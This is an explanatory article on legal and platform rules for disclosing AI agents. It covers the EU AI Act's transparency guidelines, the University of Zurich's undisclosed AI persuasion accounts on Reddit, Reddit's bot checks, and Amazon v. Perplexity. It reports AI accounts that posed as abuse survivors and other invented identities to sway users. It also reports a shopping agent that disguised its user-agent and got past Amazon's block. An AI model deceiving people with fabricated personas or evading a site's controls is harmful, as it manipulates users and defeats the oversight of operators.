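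Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. An inspector can buy the agent, have it write to a colleague and see whether the label appears. The EU's nature disclosure rule is therefore easier to enforce without identifying anyone than California's law, under which a prosecutor has to find the person behind an account. An inspector who has only an unlabelled message from an unknown sender faces the same difficulty as the prosecutor, but because the EU rule covers how the product is designed, the authority can start by testing products instead.

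### The sentence added in July

The May draft did not include the duty to disclose the principal. Its paragraph on agents stated that Article 50(1) covers them, and added that a provider often can't predict whether an agent will interact with a human. In that case, the Commission wrote, the provider should instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is likely to interact with people.

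Paragraph 31 of the July text keeps this rule and adds a new one before it. Providers must design agents to reveal that they are artificial and to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reasons are that people need to know where an interaction comes from and who delegated authority to the agent, and that somebody must be accountable for the consequences. Accountability was also Pasquale's reason for his 2017 rule on robots. Paragraph 31 covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things, as well as an agent that works in the background while another agent talks to the human.

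Law firms noticed the change quickly. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) calls the duty a "dual disclosure requirement" and advises product teams to check that their agents name the principal at the point of contact. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* says the Commission has given Article 50(1) a "decisively agentic reading". Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) describes the duty as one to disclose the principal's "identity", a word that does not appear in the Commission's sentence.

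These firms mostly advise companies, and a company usually loses little when its agent names it. An airline, for example, wants customers to know they are writing to the airline. The main concern in Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) is that repeated notices will annoy customers. Neither Reed Smith nor Faegre Drinker considers how the rule would affect a private individual who uses an agent for an errand. Privacy groups and data protection authorities appear to have published little or nothing on this question.

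### How far the second duty rests on law

Article 50(1) requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. It does not mention the principal for whom a system acts. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also published the guidelines provisionally. Its cover note of July 20, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), explained that the Commission would formally adopt them once all the translations were ready, and that they would apply only from then.

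A regulator therefore can't fine a company for ignoring paragraph 31. It would have to show that the company violated Article 50(1), and the company could argue in court that an agent satisfies that article by disclosing that it is an AI.

The regulator could reasonably argue that the notice should also identify the agent's principal, because EU courts read laws in the light of their purpose. According to the AI Act's preamble, the notice should help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they are told. Someone who gets an email asking for a deposit on a flat needs to know whose AI sent it, as well as that an AI sent it, to judge it well. The Commission lists impersonation and fraud among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, and knowing the principal helps against both.

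But the rest of the guidelines fit this reading poorly. The paragraph on what a notice must contain mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other side. The Commission's example of a proper notice in an agent's email is an AI label at the top that does not name the principal. Article 50(1) also lacks the wording EU legislators have used elsewhere to require a name. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires commercial messages to make clear on whose behalf they are sent, and a 2024 regulation requires political advertisements to identify their sponsor.

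Oliver Belitz, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, raised the problem of authority before the new sentence was added. Writing about the May draft in Conventus Law (2026), he pointed out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". The Commission had considered covering agents in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, but chose not to. He noted that it was now using guidance to answer a question the legislation had left open. The May draft required agents only to disclose that they were AI, so his point applies with more force to the July version.

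Requiring an agent to say whom it acts for raises a further problem when that person is a private individual. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and free expression, and any limit on those rights must be "provided for by law". A rule that makes people reveal their identity whenever they write through an agent limits at least their right to data protection, and a sentence in non-binding guidelines is a weak basis for that limit.

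The second duty therefore has a firm legal basis for many businesses, which consumer and advertising law already requires to identify themselves, but a weak one for Ana. It may still affect her. Belitz expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely, and a company facing a fine of up to €15 million has little reason to challenge the duty in court for its customers' sake. However, the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, doesn't mention the second duty. Neither does *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), in which AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains Article 50(1) to companies and confirms that it covers agents.

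### Three emails from Ana's agent

Suppose Ana tells her agent to send three emails. One asks a landlord whether he accepts dogs in a flat he has advertised, another asks a fertility clinic how long its waiting list is, and the third tells a newspaper that Ana's employer has falsified safety records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the recipient of such an email is also affected by the agent's actions and may not know that an AI sent it.

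Under Article 50(1), each email must say that it comes from an AI agent. Paragraph 31 would also require each email to disclose whom the agent acts for, in this case Ana. A line saying that the agent acts for her, with her full name, would satisfy any reading of that paragraph. It is unclear whether the line could instead use a pseudonym or simply "a prospective tenant".

The wording of the guidelines gives Ana some grounds for staying anonymous. Paragraph 31 refers to "the person" and does not mention a name or contact details. The Commission is more exact elsewhere. A publisher that wants to leave the AI label off an AI-written article because an editor has reviewed it should publish the "identity and contact details" of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and even then a job title can replace a person's name. The Commission also wants disclosures to be feasible and proportionate. When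 a provider can't predict whom an agent will meet, as with one that runs any errand Ana thinks of, the agent must "disclose itself as such", which seems to mean only that it must say it is an AI agent.

The Commission's interest in accountability counts against her. The landlord learns from "a prospective tenant" that somebody sent the agent, but not whom to pursue if the agent makes a promise and Ana breaks it. A lasting pseudonym with a working reply address would serve that interest better. The landlord could answer and complain, and if he suffered a real loss, a court could order the software company to identify its customer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a similar arrangement of Facebook. Such a pseudonym seems to fit paragraph 31 best for private individuals, though no authority has endorsed this reading.

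How much the landlord needs to know also changes over time. He needs Ana's name for a lease but not to answer a question about dogs, and a name can reveal an ethnic background that some landlords hold against applicants. The clinic can describe its waiting list to anyone. The newspaper will probably want to know who its source is before it prints the story, but sources usually decide when to identify themselves and to which reporter. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report wrongdoing anonymously and suffer retaliation after they are identified. An agent that put Ana's name in its first email to a shared newsroom inbox would make the decision to identify herself for her.

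Data protection law strengthens Ana's position. Her name is personal data, so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the software company needs a legal basis for sending it to a stranger. A legal obligation can serve as that basis only if it comes from EU or national law, so non-binding guidelines do not suffice. The company could instead rely on its contract with Ana if giving her name is necessary for the errand, as it is for a lease application but not for the question about dogs. The GDPR also limits companies to the data they need for a given purpose, so an agent that gives its principal's full name in every message by default is hard to justify.

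The strictest rules apply to the clinic email, because it links Ana's name to a question about fertility treatment and so reveals something about her health. Companies may generally handle health data only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception. The Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. The GDPR doesn't apply to Ana when she acts for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the company that supplies her agent.

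Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published guidance on agents that is relevant to these emails, although it deals mostly with agents used at work. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*, people must be told if an agent passes their personal data to new recipients, so the company should tell Ana that landlords and clinics will receive her name before it sends the first email. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* reports that the AEPD also wants an agent's memory kept separate for each activity, with strict limits on how long it keeps anything. Without that separation, the agent might mention the clinic to the landlord while explaining when Ana can view the flat.

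The conflict is easier to avoid at work. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* describes the AEPD's example of an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar and books the transport and hotel. That agent can state that it acts for the employer. The hotel will eventually need a guest's name, but the duty to disclose the principal does not require the agent to give it.

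### Proving an agent's identity with a digital wallet

An agent that claims to act for one person may be working for a thief, so the Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. Footnote 21 of the guidelines gives EU Digital Identity Wallets as an example. These are apps for storing official documents and proofs, and every member state must offer one by the end of 2026. The footnote also mentions European Business Wallets, a version for companies that the Commission has proposed.

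A wallet holds electronic attestations, which are statements that an issuer has signed cryptographically. A university can attest that someone has a degree, for example, and an employer can check the signature without calling the university. According to the footnote, wallets could also hold attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. Ana's agent might then present the clinic with a signed statement that it may make appointments for the holder of a certain wallet, and the clinic's software would check the signature. The Commission does not explain who would issue such a statement or how an agent would access a person's wallet.

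The law on wallets allows more anonymity than the footnote suggests. It requires wallets to let people reveal one fact without the rest, so an attestation could prove that Ana has authorised the agent without giving her name. It also lets people use pseudonyms, which businesses may not refuse unless EU or national law requires identification. A clinic that demanded Ana's legal name from her agent would have to cite such a law and could not rely on paragraph 31.

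Companies may ask for more information than they need because the wallet makes it easy. Today Ana can give the restaurant a friend's name, and nobody checks. Once agents routinely carry government-backed proof of who sent them, a restaurant may treat an agent without it as suspect. Even an attestation that omits her name lets others link her errands if it looks the same every time. The signature schemes that websites already use to recognise agents have a similar problem.

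### When a person presses send

Ana can avoid both disclosures if she has the agent draft the emails, then reads and sends them herself. The landlord is then no longer interacting directly with the AI system. In paragraph 30, the Commission confirms that AI-written replies need no notice if they are "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the main people in the conversation. The May draft lacked this line. The July version also states that the mere possibility of human review is not enough to avoid the notice.

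This rule exempts people who write with the help of a tool. A man who has a chatbot draft his complaint to the council can still sign it with a made-up name, just as he could if he had written it himself. The Californian charity volunteer who approves 400 posts in an hour would probably not meet the European standard, because nobody can properly review a post in nine seconds.

The Commission doesn't define "properly" in paragraph 30. It is more specific about AI-written articles on matters of public interest, which need no label if a human has reviewed them and someone holds editorial responsibility. As DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) summarises it, the reviewer must have the competence, information and time to judge the text and real authority to change or reject it. Regulators may borrow this test for emails and chats, though a tenant wouldn't need an editor's competence to check a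 message about her own dog.

The exemption is least useful to the people who depend most on agents. A witness with little German can't properly review a German email, and a man whose disability makes handling each message exhausting may want an agent so that he doesn't have to. Their messages must carry the AI label and, under paragraph 31, their own identity, while someone who can review and approve the same text can send it without either.

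Review also has to be provable, as AB 410 would have required. If the seller of a drafting tool logs who opened each draft and for how long, the log could identify an anonymous writer more reliably than a name typed at the bottom of an email.

### Private users and home-made agents

The AI Act frees people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission widened this exclusion between May and July. Under its draft, someone who made a deepfake of their mayor and shared it on social media to criticise local policy had to label it, because a contribution to public debate was not purely personal. The July version drops that example and lists deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity as an excluded use. An anonymous critic of the mayor therefore has no duty to label the video, although other laws, such as defamation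 law, still apply.

The exclusion ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity. A blogger who lives on subscriptions and publishes AI-written reports about the town council is a deployer. She can label the reports as AI-generated and stay anonymous. If she reviews them properly and wants to leave the label off, under the guidelines she should publish the identity and contact details of the person or function responsible. "The editor" and an email address might be enough, but leaving the label off may still mean giving up some of her anonymity.

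None of this changes what Ana's agent does, because Article 50(1) places the duty on the software company, and the personal-use exclusion does not exempt providers. The company must build the notice into the agent even if every customer uses it privately. If Ana finds an instruction that makes the agent omit the notice, she does not violate Article 50 herself, but the company may have to show that its design was adequate.

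Ana's position is less certain if she builds the agent herself. The Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but according to the Commission, people who publish only components, such as a model or a software tool, do not have to provide the notice. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals who develop a system and put it into service under their own name. If Ana downloads several components and assembles them into an agent for her own errands, she may be the only person who fits that definition. Read literally, the Act would then require her to build in the notice, and paragraph 31 would require her to name herself. The Commission's examples of organisations that build systems for their own use are companies and public authorities. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist, although the guidelines contain no clear exemption for one.

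### Undercover agents

Article 50(1) does not apply to AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Commission's examples include an "AI-undercover agent" and systems that investigators use to communicate with people who may be involved in crime. Public authorities other than the police can also use the exception. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and include safeguards for other people's rights. It need not mention AI if it already permits the type of operation in general, so some existing laws on undercover policing may be enough.

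This matters for anonymous people. Suppose members of a pseudonymous forum discuss where to buy illegal drugs. A human officer can join under a false name and try to learn who they are, but has time for only a few. An AI agent could hold a friendly conversation with every member for months, ask about the weather, work and trains, and combine the answers until they fit only one person. Many members will have committed no crime. The exception removes the one notice that might have warned them, and their protection depends on national rules about undercover work, most of which legislators wrote with human officers in mind.

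The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. A police chatbot that collects tips, an AI fraud hotline or a virtual assistant that takes witness statements must disclose that it is an AI. A European witness who reports a murder through such a chatbot would know from the notice that she is talking to a machine, but not whether the site records her IP address.

### Research and testing

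The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. They do not have to give the notice, because it would ruin the experiment. If someone also uses the system for another purpose, the duty applies to that use.

A separate exclusion covers testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's test in Philadelphia took place on live websites with a model that was already on sale. If Claude had sent its tip to a European police force after August 2, 2026, Anthropic could hardly have relied on this exclusion. The company might have argued that a one-way form is not an interaction, although the tip invited the police to reply. If the duty applied, the message would have had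 to state that an AI sent it and, under paragraph 31, that the AI was acting for Anthropic. Naming Anthropic would have given the police the information they lacked without exposing any private person.

The research exclusion leaves the people in an experiment with less protection. In May the Commission mentioned that it was preparing separate guidelines on research, and in July it added a reminder that research ethics standards and data protection law still apply. But if a university runs undisclosed agents solely for scientific research on a forum where people discuss their lives under pseudonyms, Article 50(1) gives the forum's members no right to know. Whether they find out depends on the university's ethics board, the forum's own rules and the researchers.

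## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

On April 26, 2025, the volunteer moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there without telling anyone. Some members had argued with these accounts over the winter, believing they were people. The forum had about 3.8 million members, according to a *Washington Post* report by Ho (2025), and Reddit users mostly post under pseudonyms.

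Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", which the researchers could use to measure persuasion. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft, describes the researchers' method and is the only source for the persuasion rates below. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three groups. In the first, the AI models saw only the post. In the second, they also received a profile of the poster. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style.

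Another model made each profile by reading the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessing their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The profile contained no name, but details like these make a pseudonymous person easier to identify. The guesses then went into the instructions for models that included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they presumably passed through those companies' servers.

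The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

Many of the comments used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers' instructions, quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, prohibited the model from lying about facts and real events but let it "make up a persona". The instructions also told the model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers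 used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

### How persuasive the comments were

The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 posts. Comments written with a profile earned a delta 18% of the time, those written without a profile 17%, and those in the forum's style 9%. The human rate was about 3%, based only on direct replies to the original post, which must challenge the poster's view under the forum's rules. The researchers credited a human reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it.

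That way of counting favoured the humans, but other parts of the comparison favoured the software. Each AI comment was chosen over 15 others, while the human average includes hurried replies. The draft partly addresses this by comparing the accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The accounts that used profiles still did better than 99% of them. Willison raised a more serious objection, that debaters who are free to invent personal stories might beat honest ones whether or not they are machines. More than half of the researchers' posts were also deleted, and the draft does not make clear whether they removed deleted posts from the human baseline too.

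The researchers guessed the ethnicity and politics of pseudonymous people, but the profiles made almost no difference. The gap between 18% and 17% is far smaller than the margin of error. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that two larger studies in *Science* and *Nature* found that chatbots persuade people more by overwhelming them with facts, some of them fabricated, than by tailoring arguments to the individual. A ban on profiling would therefore have protected the posters' privacy but left the accounts about as persuasive.

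### Who had to answer for it

The members found out only because the researchers told the moderators, as a planned last step of the study. "We recognize that our experiment broke the community rules", the researchers wrote in a note that the moderators published (reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

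The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Its ethics commission replied that the risks were minimal and the insights important, though it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. After several days of public anger, the researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and said they would stop using the data. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

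The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The advice was not binding. The draft states that the committee approved the study. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

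The researchers have stayed anonymous, citing fear of reprisals, and the university withheld their names on privacy grounds. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but told Swissinfo that she did not yet know whether the university or individuals had carried out the research. With operator disclosure, she would have known whom to investigate, but the researchers would have had to publish their names if they had acted on their own.

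### Whether disclosure laws would have applied

California's bot law applies only to bots used to sell something or influence an election, so it would not have covered the experiment's accounts, which argued about subjects such as dangerous dogs, housing costs and the Middle East. AB 410 would have removed that condition, but it covered only bots that communicate autonomously, and the researchers could have said that theirs did not, because a researcher had reviewed every comment.

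The EU's disclosure duty took effect more than a year after the experiment ended, and it excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. A lobbying firm that ran the same accounts today could not use that exclusion. It might argue that a human reviewed its messages, but the Commission's exemption for reviewed messages applies only if the human is the main person in the conversation. Someone who only screens out harmful comments would struggle to qualify.

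The rules that clearly prohibited the accounts were private rules, not laws. The forum's rules banned AI comments, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the invented personas also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

### Whether a label changes minds

Several experiments suggest that labeling an argument as AI-written does little to reduce its persuasiveness. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the messages, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference even though nearly everyone believed it.

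Conversations seem to work similarly. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which 955 people each discussed a doubtful belief they held with GPT-4o, which used facts to argue against it. Their belief weakened whether or not they recognised they were talking to an AI. Labelling an AI may even make it more persuasive. Dylan Walsh's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports Stanford research suggesting that people may find an argument they would normally ignore more credible when it comes from an AI than from a human.

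These studies tested arguments, whereas many of the Zurich comments relied on personal stories. A story about being abused at 15 is worthless as evidence once readers know an AI wrote it, while an argument about teachers' pay can be judged without knowing who made it. A label would probably have weakened those comments much more than the experiments suggest, although nobody appears to have tested this. The distinction also matters in American courts, where a state has to show what harm a compelled label prevents, because false personal stories are a stronger justification than persuasion in general.

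### Telling an AI account from a person

According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no member of the forum raised the suspicion that the accounts were using AI. People do little better when they are looking for a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then pick out the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona.

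Reddit's software was better than the forum's members at detecting the AI accounts. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, according to *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. The order of events is somewhat unclear, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Lee's statement that Reddit had not known about the experiment is consistent with this, because a filter can detect a fake account without revealing who runs it or why.

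A filter of this kind has to collect data about everyone. In 2021 a fault briefly let some moderators see Reddit's internal notes on posts it had removed as spam. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) shows that a note could include the account's age, the user's internet provider and email domain, their browser and language settings, and a fingerprint of their encrypted connection. Even without a name, these details can help link two accounts that one person wants to keep separate.

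Repetitive posting does not prove that an account is automated. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) studied the practice on Reddit and points out that people do it by hand as well as with software. Judging accounts by their writing instead can wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran English essays by non-native speakers through seven AI-text detectors, which on average misclassified more than half of them as machine-written. A witness with little English could be flagged for her style even if she had written her tip without help.

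### Reddit's labels and its check for humans

In May 2025, weeks after the experiment became public, Reddit CEO Steve Huffman wrote that the company would need to know whether its users were human. "But we never want to know your name or who you are," he added, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit considers World for proof of personhood, age verification*. A detailed plan followed on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

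Since March 31, Reddit has shown an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts that follow its rules, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can register their accounts to receive the label. Readers can then see that an account is automated, but the developer's registration stays with Reddit. A moderator who uses a script for routine chores might also receive the label, even if she types all her comments herself. Huffman acknowledged this grey area, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

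If an unlabelled account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting too fast, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it and restrict the account if none arrives. Huffman promised that such requests would be rare. The methods differ in what they expose:

- **Passkeys** are the method Reddit started with. A passkey is a cryptographic key on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit learns that somebody probably unlocked a device, and the fingerprint never leaves it.
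- **World ID**, which relies on iris scans, is the outside service that Huffman named as an example. It would tell Reddit that the user is a distinct person without giving a name. Semafor's *Reddit considers iris scanning Orb developed by a Sam Altman startup* had reported talks about it in June 2025, but the March post did not commit Reddit to using it.
- **Government ID** is the last resort, for countries whose laws require it. Huffman's post called such services "the least secure, least private, and least preferred", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

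Reddit already uses an outside company, Persona, for age checks in the United Kingdom. Users send it a selfie or an official document such as a passport, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*. Persona therefore sees a face and possibly a name. This process is separate from the check for bots, but users who have to submit a passport may not care much about the difference.

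The passkey check would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. A researcher who was already reviewing every comment could also have touched a fingerprint sensor when Reddit asked, and could have used the same finger for all 34 accounts. Huffman has said the question is whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. He also declined to restrict AI-written text that people post themselves, leaving that to each forum. A limit of one account per person would have hindered the researchers, but it would also stop people from opening a second account to ask about an illness or a violent partner.

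### Why most of the people flagged may be human

Even an accurate detector can send more people than bots to be checked, because there are so many more people. For example, imagine a site with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them bots, and a detector that catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the humans. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 bots and 19,800 of the 990,000 humans, so about two thirds of the accounts being checked would belong to people.

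The result depends heavily on the assumptions. All of them are invented except the 62% in the second row, which is the share of the Zurich accounts that Reddit removed.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 1% | 62% | 2% | 6,200 | 19,800 | 76% |
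| 1% | 95% | 0.2% | 9,500 | 1,980 | 17% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% helps human users far more than catching extra bots does. A site can usually do this by flagging only the most blatant cases, but then it misses more careful operators, such as the Zurich researchers. Reddit does not appear to have published its error rates. It had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so a check that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would affect about 121,000 people.

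If the detector in the first row ran once a month and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag more than a fifth of the humans at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably misidentify the same people repeatedly, such as those who use a VPN or dictate their posts.

The effect on anonymity depends on what the flagged people have to do next. Touching a sensor on their phone would take a few seconds, but uploading a passport would mean that 19,800 people who broke no rule had to identify themselves to a company so that the site could look for 10,000 bots.

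### How users replied

According to PPC Land, many Reddit users welcomed the labels but opposed the checks, and several said they would leave if Reddit made identification mandatory. One said Instagram had wrongly flagged her as automated. She said she sent in videos of herself but failed to get her account back and found no human to appeal to.

Others worried about malicious reports, as EFF had with California's bill, because Reddit plans to treat users' complaints, including comments that merely call somebody a bot, as a signal. Huffman's post described no specific safeguard against such reports. Privacy groups appear to have published little about the scheme.

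Reddit has continued to remove bots without asking anyone for proof. According to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026), Reddit's AI systems were blocking about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day by July 2026. Some of this work targets AI-written marketing, as Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes. Marketers post on Reddit partly because AI chatbots often cite it. An undisclosed AI account that praises a mattress so that chatbots will cite the praise fits California's law much better than the Zurich accounts did, because someone is trying to make a sale.

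### Logging in to read

In October 2026 Reddit announced that people would have to log in even to read the site. Huffman gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026). Reddit may also have had commercial reasons, since its visits from search engines had fallen sharply (Hutchinson, *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience*, 2026). Users objected, and some predicted that the site would decline (TechRadar, *I knew it was going to get worse*). On December 7, Reddit said that it was expanding age verification and that this would help it move to logged-in access (Bell, *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls*, 2026).

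A login requirement would not have kept out the Zurich accounts, because they already had to log in to post. It mainly affects people who only read. Someone who wants to know how others left a violent partner has been able to read those discussions without an account. She will now need one. She can use a made-up name, but Reddit will be able to link every discussion she opens to that account. If she also has to pass an age check, she may have to show her face or an identity document before she can read them.

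## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether a shopping agent must announce itself

Customers must log in to buy from Amazon, so the company knows their names, but it can't always tell whether a customer or the customer's software is shopping. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. If Ana asks the Assistant to order a kettle, it uses Amazon's site while logged in as her. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused.

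### From a blocked agent to an injunction

Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent shortly before the suit, gives Amazon's version of events. According to the letter, in November 2024 Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected that customers could have trouble returning what they bought this way, and Perplexity agreed to stop.

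Amazon noticed the Assistant in August 2025. The agent used customers' own accounts, and Comet sent Amazon the same user-agent string as Google's Chrome, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. A user-agent string is the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website, and the protocol doesn't prevent a browser from sending a false one. Amazon blocked the agent when Perplexity refused to identify it. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block.

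The letter demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and "respect decisions Amazon makes" about them. Amazon wanted to recognise the Assistant partly to be able to block it. Perplexity called the threat "bullying" in a blog post quoted in The Star's *Amazon sues Perplexity over 'agentic' shopping tool* (2025). According to CX Dive, it also told customers that Amazon did not believe in their right to have an assistant.

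The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on California's counterpart. Neither law requires software to identify itself. Amazon argued instead that Perplexity had no permission to enter customers' accounts with a disguised agent after Amazon had told it to stop.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal. At the June hearing, one of its judges worried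 about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The court vacated the injunction on August 4.

### Whose computer contacts Amazon

The ruling depended on the route that Ana's order takes:

1. Comet, running on Ana's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
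3. Perplexity's AI works out the next step, such as clicking a button, and sends the instruction back.
4. Comet carries out the click, and Amazon receives the request from Ana's computer.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion's description of the exchange of screenshots and instructions. Ana's password never leaves her computer, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity.

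To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "access". The court took it to mean entering a computer system and held that only a person can do that. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason.

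This reasoning is open to question, because Perplexity's servers choose each click and Ana may be in another room. The court considered that too little control. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook data with their permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case but did not overrule it.

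### What the ruling left open

The claim failed on the question of "access", so the court did not have to decide whether Amazon had withdrawn its permission or whether Comet's false user-agent string mattered. It also did not decide whether an agent has a duty to identify itself. Two bills in Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and the AI AGENT Act, address identification directly.

Agents that run on a company's own servers are in a weaker legal position. Some providers run the browser on their own machines and send the user only the result. The provider's computer then contacts Amazon directly, so the main reason for the Ninth Circuit's decision does not apply.

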